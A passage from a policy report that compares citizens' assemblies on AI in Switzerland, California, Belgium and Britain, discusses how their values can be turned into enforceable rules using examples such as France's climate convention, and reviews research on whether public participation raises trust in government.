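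The report lists 20 proposals under these headings, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Most are specific measures, but under the first issue members called for someone to "determine the degree of state involvement" without saying what it should be.

Their values are easier to find in the preamble, which sums up their closing remarks. It describes AI as a "good servant, bad master". Members did not want AI to make decisions for them, and they wanted everyone to be free not to use it. If the welfare agency accepted that freedom, it would have to offer claimants a route without AI, which in the earlier example takes five weeks instead of a day. Members didn't discuss whether people who opt out should accept a longer wait or whether everyone else should pay for more caseworkers.

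Members asked for lasting public funding for AI research, and gave EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss AI model, as examples. This proposal deserves some suspicion because Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center had given the opening lecture, which covered Swiss AI initiatives. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they might have made the same proposal without the lecture, since 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. Still, an organiser that could gain from a recommendation should let someone else introduce the subject.

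Two members of the national parliament spoke on the first day, but no authority had committed to responding. The organisers describe the proposals as working material for later debates.

### Engaged California

The Californian programme is the largest of the five and the only one that a government has tied to its decisions in advance. Governor Gavin Newsom announced it in February 2025. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, from the Governor of California, names Taiwan's online consultations as the model. The state first tried the programme with survivors of the Los Angeles fires, who cast 3,977 votes on policy options and settled on their five greatest needs. It then tried the programme with state employees.

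Engaged California's AI programme was its first open to every resident. The questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). In it, people described how AI was affecting their work, suggested what the government should do, and could ask to join live discussions. Officials then held a lottery among those who had asked, and small groups with facilitators talked online about topics drawn from the answers (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you*). The partners included Carnegie California, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the University of California, Berkeley.

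Engaged California's results page puts participation at over 2,700 people. The state published its report on 13 October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three themes had the strongest support:

- holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
- setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely

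Individual participants asked for openness about data centres, bias testing before models are released, and more peer-reviewed studies of the companies' "black box".

None of the three themes is mainly about jobs, which is odd because the state had asked about work and the economy. Perhaps people used the form to raise what bothered them most, which would be informative because they had to go beyond the question to do so. But the way comments are sorted can also produce such a result. GovTech reports that officials used an AI model to explore the comments and help categorize them. Suppose 40% of comments are about jobs, and the model divides them equally between retraining, pay, layoffs and hiring. If another 15% are about companies' liability and stay in one category, liability comes first because each jobs category has only 10%. To rule this out, a reader needs to know how many comments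 are in each category and who defined the categories.

The figure of 2,700 also needs careful interpretation, because the participants were about one Californian in 14,000 and all of them volunteered. Only a smaller group went on to the discussions, so much of the material is first answers rather than considered opinions. The lottery could choose only among people who had found the questionnaire, filled it in and asked to continue. In Switzerland, where invitations were random, the share of graduates was five percentage points higher among people who volunteered for the assembly than among those who answered the survey. California's first stage had no random invitations. Jeffery Marino, who directs the office in charge, conceded to GovTech that the results depend on how well the state publicises the programme.

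The state wanted the small groups to reflect California's workforce. That suits a question about jobs but is a poor fit for the theme of data centres, whose neighbours include pensioners and children. The volunteers' views on safety do not seem to have been unusual, since majorities had already favoured putting safety before innovation in a poll of 1,601 Californian adults by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a partner in the programme.

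Participants ranked themes by support, which is different from ranking values. Accountability, the environment and safety rarely conflict with one another, but they do conflict with cheap services, fast releases and jobs in the AI industry. Officials can't tell from the order of the three themes how much of these benefits Californians would give up.

On 21 May, two weeks after the questionnaire opened, the governor ordered state agencies to incorporate the findings on AI "to the extent practicable". He gave the order before anyone knew the findings, which counts in its favour, but each agency can judge what is practicable.

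It is harder to tell what the findings changed. In September, before the report came out, the state adopted laws that give communities more control over data centres' use of land, water and electricity (CBS News, *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*). On 18 September the governor told agencies to develop AI safety rules, having vetoed tougher ones two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in November. These measures closely fit two of the three themes. Officials had held the questionnaire answers since July and may have used them, but they may equally have done what they already intended and welcomed the support. An agency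 could clear this up by publishing a list of its decisions and any finding that changed each one.

### Shared values and different meanings

| Group | Put first | Named without ranking |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Civil rights, over technical accuracy | Better diagnosis, public safety, privacy |
| Belgium | Human responsibility, over whatever a machine adds in medicine; social benefit, over energy use | European values and speed; freedom and security |
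| Britain | Need, as a condition for using AI at all | Fairness, social connection, growth, future generations |
| Switzerland | Human control and the freedom not to use AI | Access, work, copyright, the role of the state |
| California | Three themes, by level of support | What should give way to them |

Participants in all five places raised fairness. The American assembly feared discrimination, the Belgian group wanted to "leave no one behind", and one participant in California called for bias tests. The Belgian, British and Swiss groups all wanted to protect human contact, an aim few governments include in their plans for AI.

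Responsibility also recurs, but it means different things. The Americans and Californians wanted companies to answer for harm after it happens, while the Belgians wanted a person involved when the decision is made. If the supplier of the welfare system compensated every claimant it wrongly refused, and no caseworker reviewed any files, the arrangement would largely satisfy the Californians but violate the Belgian principle. A government that reported only that "citizens everywhere want accountability" would hide its choice about which kind to require.

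The groups differ most over growth. The Belgians worried about Europe falling behind and wanted more investment, while the British participants doubted that AI-led growth would do much for the public good. This difference probably reflects the questions they were asked, with national character playing little part. The Belgian organisers asked about Europe's future and stressed that it was behind the United States and China, while the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what is good for people and communities. The environment was among California's top themes and Belgium's nine messages, but the Swiss mentioned it only as one of the topics the public should learn about.

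### How much the agreement proves

A close vote in a group this small is weak evidence of national opinion, but the Belgians passed all nine of their messages almost unanimously. The size of the groups is therefore not the main reason for doubt.

Shared influences are a bigger problem. Suppose a well-informed public would split evenly on whether a person should make the final decision. A random group would favour the person about half the time, and five independent groups would all do so only about 3% of the time. Agreement among all five would be good evidence that the public isn't split. But suppose the speakers in every group lean the same way, giving each group a 90% chance of favouring the person. All five would favour the person 59% of the time, even though the public would split evenly after hearing balanced speakers.

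The real groups lie somewhere between these cases. Five different teams ran them, but the speakers came largely from universities and the AI field, and most of the organisers believe in deliberation and want it to look productive. Some of the groups are also connected. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which advised California, took part in a forum on AI agents. According to Stanford FSI, participants there preferred low-risk tasks and accepted riskier ones if they had safeguards such as user control. That agrees well with the other groups, but it isn't wholly independent evidence.

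A comparison in Petit and Oleart's article suggests how much an organiser's habits can affect a panel's conclusions. Missions Publiques, one of the firms behind the Belgian panel, had also helped to run a European Commission panel on virtual worlds in 2023. Its 150 members had to say what should guide "desirable and fair virtual worlds", a question that again assumed the technology would go ahead. At one session the organisers played a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without presenting a critical view alongside it. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation, and, like the Belgian panel, it asked for European investment. Because the two panels shared an organiser and had similar questions and demonstrations, their agreement should count as weaker evidence than agreement between independent panels.

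Conclusions that go against the organisers' interests or briefing are better evidence of what citizens themselves think than agreement is. The Belgian members criticised the treatment of deepfakes in a law their hosts had just helped to finalise. Californians, asked about jobs, made demands about liability and data centres. A slanted briefing can't easily explain either result, though it could easily explain why a Swiss assembly at EPFL wanted more money for research there.

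### What the groups found that polls had not

The Swiss exercise allows the most direct comparison, because its survey and assembly drew participants from the same invitations. When survey respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, only 9% of the choices went to preventing unemployment and supporting workers. After four days, assembly members made work one of their five issues and proposed a related tax. In the survey, 90% agreed that an AI system should always tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Assembly members proposed the reverse, a label for work made by humans, which the questionnaire had not offered as an option. This may be more practical, since people who use AI to deceive will not label it, while artists have good reason to prove that their pictures are their own.

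The groups could also say they didn't know. After spending part of three weekends on the economy, the Belgian group reported that it wasn't ready to give a full answer. This should make governments more careful with any poll on taxing AI.

The citizens' most useful addition was their reasons, which help show whether a priority should still hold as technology improves. The Belgian participants wrote in their message on research that AI doesn't tire and is less prone to error, but in their message on human involvement they still left the decision to the doctor because a person can answer for it. They didn't say how many extra wrong diagnoses they would accept to keep the decision with a doctor, which a hospital adopting their principle would soon need to know.

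## Turning citizens' values into law

The welfare assembly has agreed that before the agency refuses a claim, a person must read the file and be able to explain the decision. An official can apply that sentence to a case, but it isn't law yet. Someone still has to decide, usually after the assembly's 60 members have gone home, who counts as "a person", what happens when nobody reads the file, and who will check.

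### From a value to a test

| Step | In the welfare case | Who decides | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value priority | Human responsibility comes before speed when the agency refuses a claim | The assembly | The reasons, if officials keep only the sentence |
| Objective | Cut wrongful refusals from 500 a month to 200, and have someone who can explain each refusal | The minister, who answers to parliament | Whatever is hard to count |
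| Rule | A caseworker reads the file before any refusal and writes down the reasons | Parliament for the main duty, agency lawyers for the details | Cases that fall outside the definitions |
| Test | An auditor checks whether caseworkers catch the system's mistakes | An independent auditor, and the courts in single cases | Nearly everything, if the auditor counts only signatures |

The value can first lose some of its meaning when a minister sets the objective. To count wrongful refusals, the agency has to reinvestigate a sample of the people it has turned away, which is slow and embarrassing. Reporting that "a person reviewed 100% of refusals" is much easier, so a busy minister may well adopt that as the objective.

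Definitions can do as much damage. If the agency's lawyers define a refusal as the final rejection of a new claim, the AI system could suspend a payment, or ask for a document and close the claim after seven days without one, all without a caseworker reading anything. Either way, the claimant would have no money. The assembly would be partly to blame, because the principle it started from covered people who "lose income", and members narrowed it to refusals when they rewrote it to deal with the caseworker who signs 60 an hour.

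### A strong rule and an empty one

Two lawyers could both start from "a person must have looked at the case" and produce these drafts:

| | Empty rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks | A member of staff | A trained caseworker with the power to grant the claim |
| What they do | Approve the system's recommendation | Read the file and write the reasons in their own words |
| Which decisions | Final refusals | Any decision that stops or reduces a payment |
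| If nobody does it | The agency records an error | The decision has no effect and the agency must decide again |
| Monthly cost for 2,500 marked claims | £1,250 | £75,000 |

On the earlier figures, signing off 2,500 claims a month at 60 an hour takes about 42 hours, while reading each file for an hour takes 2,500 hours. With a caseworker's time at £30 an hour, the empty rule saves £73,750 a month compared with the strong one. Under either rule, the minister can truthfully tell parliament that a person has looked at every case. The strong rule can become the empty one without anyone acting in bad faith, if a manager with a backlog raises the hourly target a little every few months.

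An auditor who only counts signatures will pass both the caseworkers who read the files and those who sign one a minute. It is better to count how often caseworkers overrule the system. If they catch 300 mistakes among 2,500 claims marked for refusal, they overrule it 12% of the time, and a rate close to zero would be suspicious. But the rate would also fall if the AI system improved. The auditor can avoid this problem by secretly adding to the queue 50 made-up claims that are valid but marked for refusal. Caseworkers who read the files catch about three in five mistakes in the example, so they should grant around 30 of the 50, while someone signing one a minute might grant two.

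European data protection law shows how long it can take to close such a gap after the fact. Since 2018 the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company could try to avoid this rule by having a person sign off on the automated decision. Regulators said in guidance that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, more than five years after the law took effect, the EU's Court of Justice addressed another loophole in a case about the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA. It ruled that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

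### The French president's promise

Good drafting doesn't help if the institution doesn't want the rule. A commissioning body can commit itself in advance, and the most famous attempt to do this was in France. In April 2019, after months of protest against a planned rise in the carbon tax, President Macron announced a citizens' assembly on climate and promised to pass on its measures "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the government. In return, he wanted proposals that were ready to implement.

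Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, followed the convention as accredited observers. The convention lasted nine months and cost €6.7 million, against a planned €4.5 million. That is about a thousandth of the €6 billion a year that its technical advisers expected the proposals to cost. A week after the final session, Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. He used three "veto cards", which he hadn't mentioned in his promise, to reject a new preamble to the constitution, a 4% tax on company dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

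A French president couldn't have kept this promise in full. At the convention's first session, the prime minister had to tell its members that the government and parliament would still have their say. Some members of parliament suspected that the president was using the convention to bypass them, a fair objection to any promise that one branch of government makes on behalf of another. The government rewrote the proposals as a bill, the National Assembly received over 7,000 amendments to it, and the two houses agreed on a law in July 2021. Macron also failed to get the parliamentary support he needed for a referendum on adding climate and biodiversity to the first article of the constitution.

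Counts of how many of the convention's proposals were implemented differ. In early 2021, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*, the government said that it had implemented 75 proposals and was implementing another 71. These add up to 146, the number Macron had accepted, so the government counted none of the accepted proposals as dropped or weakened. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that 20% of the recommendations had been implemented as written and 51% in modified form, which would be roughly 30 and 76 proposals, with about 43 in neither category.

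A "modified" proposal can differ substantially from the original. The citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. Both versions put the climate before convenience, but the law closes far fewer routes.

Averchenkova and colleagues think the convention had more impact than people generally assume, partly because some of its proposals had not been part of the established political debate. They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. The response to detail complicates matters for anyone who wants citizens to set values and leave the means to others, because a ranking of values alone may be easier to ignore than a draft. The welfare assembly could reduce this risk by attaching one worked example to each priority, such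 as the strong rule above, and saying that the agency may replace it with anything that passes the same test.

The members themselves judged the government's follow-up more harshly, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 10 when the organisers brought them back in February 2021, before parliament debated the bill. About 20 of the 96 valid ballots were zeros. A similar number of members gave zero to measure after measure, however faithfully the government had followed each one, so some were evidently protesting. Without the zero ballots, the average would still be only about 4.2.

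Giraudet and colleagues conclude that citizens should know from the start how officials will follow up on their proposals. French organisers mostly learned to promise less. At a committee meeting for the next national convention, on the end of life, a senior representative of the host institution said this one would not write a law, and recalled the frustrations of the first attempt. On the first day of the third convention, on schools, the committee's president told members directly that they would not be writing the law. As a middle course, a minister could promise to put the assembly's priority to a parliamentary vote, in the members' own words, within six months. That would take little effort and respect parliament, and everyone could see whether the minister had kept the promise.

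### A reply to every recommendation

Most governments could accept a weaker commitment, which is to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons. If an assembly makes 20 recommendations and each answer takes three days, answering them all would take one official 60 working days, or about three months.

Officials object that a deadline may fall before they know their budget, and that it pushes them into vague answers. The budget objection is fair, though officials could say which answers depend on it. A required format can prevent some of the vagueness. For each recommendation, the agency would have to say whether it accepts, changes or rejects it, which rule will put it into effect and when, and how it answers the citizens' reasons. It could not reply only that "we share the assembly's commitment to human responsibility". A rejection with specific reasons is more useful than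 an acceptance that commits the agency to nothing, because citizens can argue with it. If the agency rejected a recommendation because reading the files costs £75,000 a month, members could reply that this comes to £250 for each wrongful refusal prevented, which is within the limit they recommended.

East Belgium, the country's small German-speaking region, has put a duty of this kind into law. In February 2019 its parliament voted unanimously to set up a permanent citizens' council of 24 people, chosen by lottery to serve for 18 months. The council picks subjects, and for each one a separate assembly of 25 to 50 people, also chosen by lottery, deliberates and writes recommendations. Members of parliament and the responsible minister then have to discuss the recommendations with the citizens in public and give reasons for any they reject. The council tracks what happens afterwards. The first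 assembly dealt with nursing care, and later ones took up inclusive schooling and housing.

The council's most unusual power is to set the agenda. In nearly every other case in this report, a government chose the question. A standing council could ask about AI in welfare before the agency considered buying any, and it would still be there later to remind the agency of the answer.

A permanent citizens' council costs more than a single assembly because it needs permanent staff and money for regular deliberations. Elected members can object that it competes with them, although in East Belgium they kept the right to reject recommendations. The larger doubt is whether the model would work in a bigger country. East Belgium has about 80,000 people and a parliament of 25 seats, so its 24-member council is almost as big as the parliament, and council members can easily reach a minister. A council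 of that size would be much easier to ignore in a country of 60 million.

### Citizens who check the draft

Much of what is lost when values become rules is lost in drafting, so it makes sense to have citizens read the draft. At the French convention, lawyers turned the proposals into 95 legal texts. Members could reject any text that seemed to misrepresent what they meant, if at least 15 of them voted against it, and they rejected five. Some organisers had opposed the vote because they thought the lawyers should be responsible for legal wording. Only 68 members took part, which suggests that people tire of checking drafts sooner than of debating.

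Paris went further and had citizens and officials draft a bill together. Its council wrote a permanent citizens' assembly into its rules in 2021. *From Recommendations to Implementation* (Chwalisz, 2025) describes how, during the 2023–24 cycle, assembly members, politicians and civil servants held three workshops to write a bill on homelessness. They compared the citizens' 43 ideas with what the city was already doing, and worked out which ideas could be combined and which had to change to be workable. The final bill had 20 measures. The assembly approved it unanimously, the council adopted it in July 2024, and the city committed to reviewing progress after a year.

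Chwalisz reports that some departments had doubted that ordinary people could improve on the work of experienced civil servants, but that the quality of the citizens' work has begun to change how departments operate. This account is sympathetic, since it comes mainly from the assembly's own secretary general and Chwalisz is also an advocate. The drop from 43 ideas to 20 measures is also hard to interpret. Some ideas were absorbed into others, but an outsider can't tell from the totals whether any uncomfortable ones disappeared. The unanimous vote is better evidence that the members accepted the trade-off.

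Working with officials can wear citizens down as well as inform them. By the third workshop, a member who has heard several times that the computer system can't pause a payment may stop asking for pauses. The welfare agency could avoid this with a separate check, bringing all 60 members back for a weekend once the draft is ready, showing them six invented cases and asking what the rule would do in each. If one case involved a suspended payment, they would notice that the definition of "refusal" didn't cover it. At £150 a day for each member, the weekend would cost £18,000 plus travel, about a quarter of what the agency would spend on a month of file checks.

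### Leaving it to a referendum

A referendum takes the decision away from officials who might weaken it, but it is by far the most expensive method. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU cost taxpayers about £130 million.

Voters don't reliably follow an assembly's recommendations. Giraudet and colleagues count three Irish referendums that followed citizens' assemblies, and only two ended the way the assembly had recommended. Chwalisz notes that Canadian assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario proposed new voting systems, which then fell short of the required majorities in referendums. In British Columbia, almost 58% voted yes in 2005, but the government required 60%. A government can appear generous at little risk by offering a referendum with a high threshold.

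The French members could have asked for a public vote on many of their measures, but they did so only for the constitutional changes and a new crime of ecocide, meaning severe destruction of nature. They had spent nine months fitting the measures together and saw the wider public as a possible threat to the package. Their decision is understandable, but it weakens their complaint about what parliament did to their proposals, since they had turned down the only route that could have bypassed parliament.

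### Taiwan's fraud law and Camden's charter

In early 2024, advertisements in which faked celebrities recommended investments were a common problem in Taiwan. That March, the digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers. From those who volunteered, it chose 447 people to discuss in small online groups how to keep information trustworthy. They favoured requiring platforms to verify advertisers' identities and holding platforms responsible for the harm if they didn't. In July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify and disclose who is advertising, and to remove fraudulent advertisements once notified. Platforms that fail to do so may have to compensate victims.

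In this case, citizens held that whoever earns money from an advertisement should share responsibility for it, and the law turned this value into a specific duty for platforms. A victim who has lost money has every reason to check whether the platform complied. The ministry that asked citizens the question was also responsible for the part of the law on online advertising, so their answers went directly to the officials in charge.

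The idea did not originate with the assembly. A 2023 change to Taiwan's securities law had already introduced identity checks for online investment advertisements, so the government was moving in this direction. The assembly probably helped to broaden the duty and speed it up. Conditions were also unusually favorable, because there were many angry victims and the cost fell mostly on foreign companies. A welfare agency that adopts the strong rule, by contrast, has to pay for it out of its own budget.

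Camden, a London borough, asked residents for principles instead of a law. Its digital chief, Tariq Khan, explains in Computing's *Breaking the doom loop* that residents' panels worked with the council, the Alan Turing Institute and the participation charity Involve to write a charter on how the council may use data and AI. The charter is based on the belief that "data rights are human rights". Khan wanted residents to feel involved in the council's use of AI rather than subjected to it.

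Starting with principles was a sensible way to involve people early. But the charter depends on the council's willingness to apply it, and Khan gives no example of a system that Camden changed or abandoned because of it. If the principles never cause trouble for a project, the charter has little effect. The council could show whether they do by publishing, for each new AI project, which principle caused the most trouble and what staff did about it.

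### Making participation permanent

California has gone furthest towards making participation on this scale a regular part of government. GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026) records that the governor signed the bill on 19 September 2026. The bill puts Engaged California, the programme behind the state's consultation on AI and work, into law from 1 January 2027. A new governor can no longer end the programme simply by losing interest in it, though the legislature can still deny it funding.

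The office in charge has to run a deliberation only if someone has selected a topic, there is money for it, and the governor has not declared a state of emergency. The money can come from the legislature or from another state body with funds to spare. Only the leaders of the two legislative houses and the secretary of government operations can select topics, and they must choose ones the state could reasonably act on. Residents have no equivalent of East Belgium's council. Outside organisations may help to pay, but they can't choose the topic or take part in the deliberation, so an AI company couldn't pay to have residents deliberate on a question that suits it.

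Every year the office must tell the legislature's joint budget committee what participants recommended, whether the state has implemented earlier recommendations and whether doing so helped. Most governments don't ask whether the changes helped. But the law doesn't require any agency to respond to a recommendation or explain why it ignored one, so the office could report the same recommendation as "not implemented" year after year.

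This may be part of why the bill passed so easily. The final Assembly vote was 79 to 0, and an earlier analysis, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2103* (2026), lists no opponents. By its estimate, the office would absorb its own costs, while other agencies might together face more than $150,000 a year in extra work, which the bill does not fund. After the programme's trial with fire survivors, Weinberg (2025), whose institution is a partner in the programme, had asked for more in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*. Weinberg wanted the state to publish decision-makers' responses and suggested that recommendations could serve as the basis for legislation, with participants knowing this at the outset. The office can still publish these responses voluntarily.

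The European Union regularly holds citizens' panels but has not required itself to respond to their recommendations. On 22 November 2026, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states finished three months of work on democratic resilience. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, they gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology. AI was one of many topics, which also included technological sovereignty and social media. The announcement gives no date for a reply. Because the panel covered so many subjects, the Commission will also easily find some recommendations it already likes.

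At the United Nations, the idea is still a campaign. The coalition behind the citizens' track that Davies proposes published recommendations on 31 July 2026 for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Missions Publiques, a firm whose business is running citizens' panels. Since the dialogue can't make law, the most the coalition can realistically get is a reply. It would be worth asking for a written one from named governments, because they can be questioned a year later about what they did, unlike "the international community".

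### Signs that the values got lost

Officials most like to quote adoption rates, which can hide the loss of citizens' main priority. Suppose the welfare assembly makes ten recommendations. Eight are for improvements such as clearer letters, staff training and a phone line. The other two require caseworkers to read files and make any refusal without a reading invalid. The agency adopts the eight and announces that it has accepted 80% of what citizens asked for, while the AI continues to refuse people by itself. The French preference for incentives over regulation is a milder case of this problem. Assembly members can guard against it by marking their two or three most important recommendations before they finish, so that outsiders can report separately on whether those were adopted.

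The final text can also be too vague to bind an agency. An agency that must "promote human-centred decisions" or "have regard to" responsibility can hardly break its duty. A reader can test the wording by trying to describe something the agency might plausibly do that would violate it. If nothing comes to mind, the assembly's text does not constrain the agency.

It is harder to detect when officials have used citizens to approve a decision they had already made. In DemNext's *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore warns that purely advisory assemblies are prone to "participation washing", much like the citizenwashing that Petit and Oleart saw in the Belgian panel. A close match between the recommendations and existing policy may be a sign of this, but it would also occur if officials had judged the public correctly. The two are easier to tell apart if, before the assembly meets, officials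 write down what they intend to do and leave the document with an auditor, then publish it with their reply. Ministers will object that this exposes unfinished advice, and some will write something vague to keep their options open. Even so, such a document from spring 2026 would have helped considerably to show whether Californians influenced that autumn's rules on data centres or merely agreed with them.

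## Whether closer agreement with the public raises trust

Campaigners for public participation often promise that it will restore trust. The promise combines three claims:

- A policy gap lowers trust.
- Closing the gap raises trust.
- Taking part in a decision raises trust, whatever the decision turns out to be.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a gap could lower trust, and closing it could still fail to raise trust, because few people hear about the change or because those who hear about it still remember the old policy.

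### People who feel they have a say

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, regularly asks people to rate their trust in their national government from 0 to 10, and counts 6 or more as trust. An average of 39% trusted their government in 2023. In the latest survey, 40% did and 43% reported low or no trust, according to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026).

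The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that trust in government is 69% among people who believe that the political system gives people like them a say, and 22% among those who feel they have no say. This gap of 47 percentage points is larger than the gaps by income worries, education, age or sex. Only 31% of people feel that they have a say, but the gap alone does not establish that giving the rest a say would greatly raise trust.

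One rival explanation is party loyalty. People who voted for a governing party are more likely to feel heard (38%, against 25% of others) and more likely to trust the government (54% against 28%). But this explains less than one might expect. Take 1,000 people, half of them government supporters, and assume that party is the only thing that affects trust:

| | Feel they have a say | Don't feel they have a say |
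|---|---|---|
| Government supporters | 190 | 310 |
| Everyone else | 125 | 375 |
| Share who would trust the government | 44% | 40% |

Party loyalty alone would produce a gap of about 4 points, which leaves 43 to explain.

A more serious problem is that trust may come first. People who already think well of the government will tend to assume that it listens. Respondents answer both questions on the same occasion, so the survey can't show which one causes the other. The trend over time also fits poorly with the idea that having a say drives trust. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* reports that trust fell between 2021 and 2023 and then held steady. In the 19 countries with comparable figures, the share of people who felt they had a say hardly moved, at 31%, 31% and 32% in the three surveys, so something else must have caused most of the fall in trust.

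### Agreement with whom?

If a policy gap lowers trust, people should think worse of governments whose policies are far from what the public wants. Hillen, Steiner and Landwehr (2024) tested something close to this in *Perceptions of policy responsiveness*, with data on almost 50,000 people and 51 governments in 28 European democracies. They measured each government's distance from each respondent's own position and from the median citizen's, then looked at whether respondents thought the government responded to what most people want.

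People consistently thought so when the government was close to their own views, both on the left-right scale and on issues such as redistribution and European integration. The government's closeness to the median citizen made no clear difference on any specific issue. On the left-right scale it did matter, but only to people whose own views were far from the government's. One likely reason is that people overestimate how many others agree with them, so when they dislike a policy, they assume most others dislike it too.

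Hillen and colleagues measured perceived responsiveness, which is related to trust but distinct from it. Other studies have found similar patterns. *Ideological Congruence and Citizen Satisfaction* (Mayne and Hakhverdian, 2017) found that people in 25 democracies were more satisfied with democracy when it matched their own views, but their satisfaction didn't depend on how well it matched everyone else's. *‘Think Like Me, and I Will Trust You’* found that people in Belgium tend to trust parliament more when their opinions are closer to those of their own party's legislators, although this depends on how much they understand about politics.

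A government can therefore lower average trust by closing the gap between its policy and the public's mean preference. In the earlier example of a scale from speed to safety, 30% of people wanted a policy at 5 and 70% wanted one at 9, so the mean was 7.8. Suppose the policy is at 9, and that a person's trust, on a 100-point scale, rises by 2 points for each point the policy moves towards their preference and falls by 2 for each point it moves away. Moving the policy to 7.8 would match the mean, but trust would fall by 2.4 points among the 70% and rise by 2.4 among the 30%, so average trust would fall by about one point.

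The effect may also be tiny for any single policy. In 23 European countries between 2002 and 2010, how closely immigration law matched people's wishes had almost no effect on their trust in politicians and institutions, except among people who strongly opposed immigration and followed politics very closely. Immigration was one of the most heated subjects in Europe at the time, and most people would find it much easier to say what they want from immigration law than from AI law. People are unlikely to lose much trust in a government over a mismatch they don't know about.

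Trust can also affect the gap between AI policy and what the public wants. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed American data from 2023 and found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of regulating AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less supportive. If trust in the government fell, the public might therefore want fewer rules, even if policy had not changed.

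The claim that closing a gap helps has a little more support. In a two-round survey experiment with 841 people, trust rose when people learned that the government had kept its election promises and fell when they learned that it had broken them. But this happened only among people who had already been satisfied with the government or who thought that keeping promises mattered. If that holds for AI, a British law that finally delivered on Labour's 2024 manifesto would do least to raise trust among people who already think badly of the government, whose trust ministers most need to win back.

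### Getting your way and getting a hearing

The claim that participation raises trust regardless of the result is easier to test by experiment, because researchers can vary the process and the result separately. The largest set of such tests comes from Sweden. In 18 of them, people read about an invented decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, researchers gave school classes about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers varied who decided (experts, representatives or everyone by direct vote) and how fair the process was, and noted whether each person got the result they wanted.

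Getting the result they preferred affected people's willingness to accept the decision about twice as much as the process did. The effect of the process came mostly from letting everyone vote directly, which a government can seldom do. Having experts decide instead of elected representatives rarely made a difference. In one of the classroom experiments, choosing representatives by lottery instead of by election did not significantly change how fair pupils thought the process was.

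People who had won a vote also judged it fairer than those who had lost. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two further survey experiments in which people who agreed with a decision likewise found it much more acceptable.

Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that comparing losers with winners is the wrong way to judge participation. Losers will always be less happy than winners, so the test should be whether they are less unhappy than they would have been if politicians had decided alone. In 12 experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, people rated a participatory process as fairer than a representative one every time, including when they lost.

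The two sets of results are compatible. A government can't give everyone the outcome they want, so even a modest effect on those who don't get it is worth having. But nearly all of this research measures whether people see one decision as fair or accept it, and someone can accept a decision about school rules without trusting the council any more than before.

### When the government ignores the advice

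Most people only hear about an assembly through the news, which usually also reports what the government did next. In the summer of 2020, 3,102 people in Flanders took part in an experiment using such stories. Some read that 50 randomly chosen citizens had discussed how to spend an extra €10 million on transport and recommended two measures. In different versions of the story, the government then adopted both, one or neither. Others read that the government had decided by itself. Participants gave all their answers on scales from 1 to 7.

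| Compared with the government deciding alone | Both measures adopted | Neither adopted |
|---|---|---|
| General trust in the Flemish government | No clear change | −0.24 |
| Trust in it to make good transport decisions | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |

Holding an assembly could lower general trust in the government but did not clearly raise it. Trust on transport rose slightly, but this rise disappeared when the comparison was with a government that had consulted experts and interest groups first.

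Adopting only one of the two measures also seemed to lower the scores, by between 0.15 and 0.32 points, though the researchers treat this result as exploratory. Partial adoption is the usual outcome. In 39 Spanish cases of citizen participation, the authorities carried out all the recommendations in about 10% of cases, some in 80%, and none in 10%. If full adoption raises trust in the relevant policy area by 0.20 points, partial adoption lowers it by 0.15, and rejection lowers it by 0.26, the average effect at these rates would be about −0.13. The French climate convention would be a typical case, since the government changed or dropped most of its proposals.

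Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, found no such backlash in Ireland. They asked 1,309 people whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week, then described a decision that went against each person's answer. On a scale from 0 to 10, involving an assembly raised the perceived fairness of the process by 0.96 points if the final decision followed its advice and by 0.45 if it didn't. Acceptance rose by 0.58 points when the decision followed the advice and did not clearly change when it didn't. Holding a referendum raised perceived fairness more, by about 1.5 points. People with little trust in politicians accounted for most of the gains.

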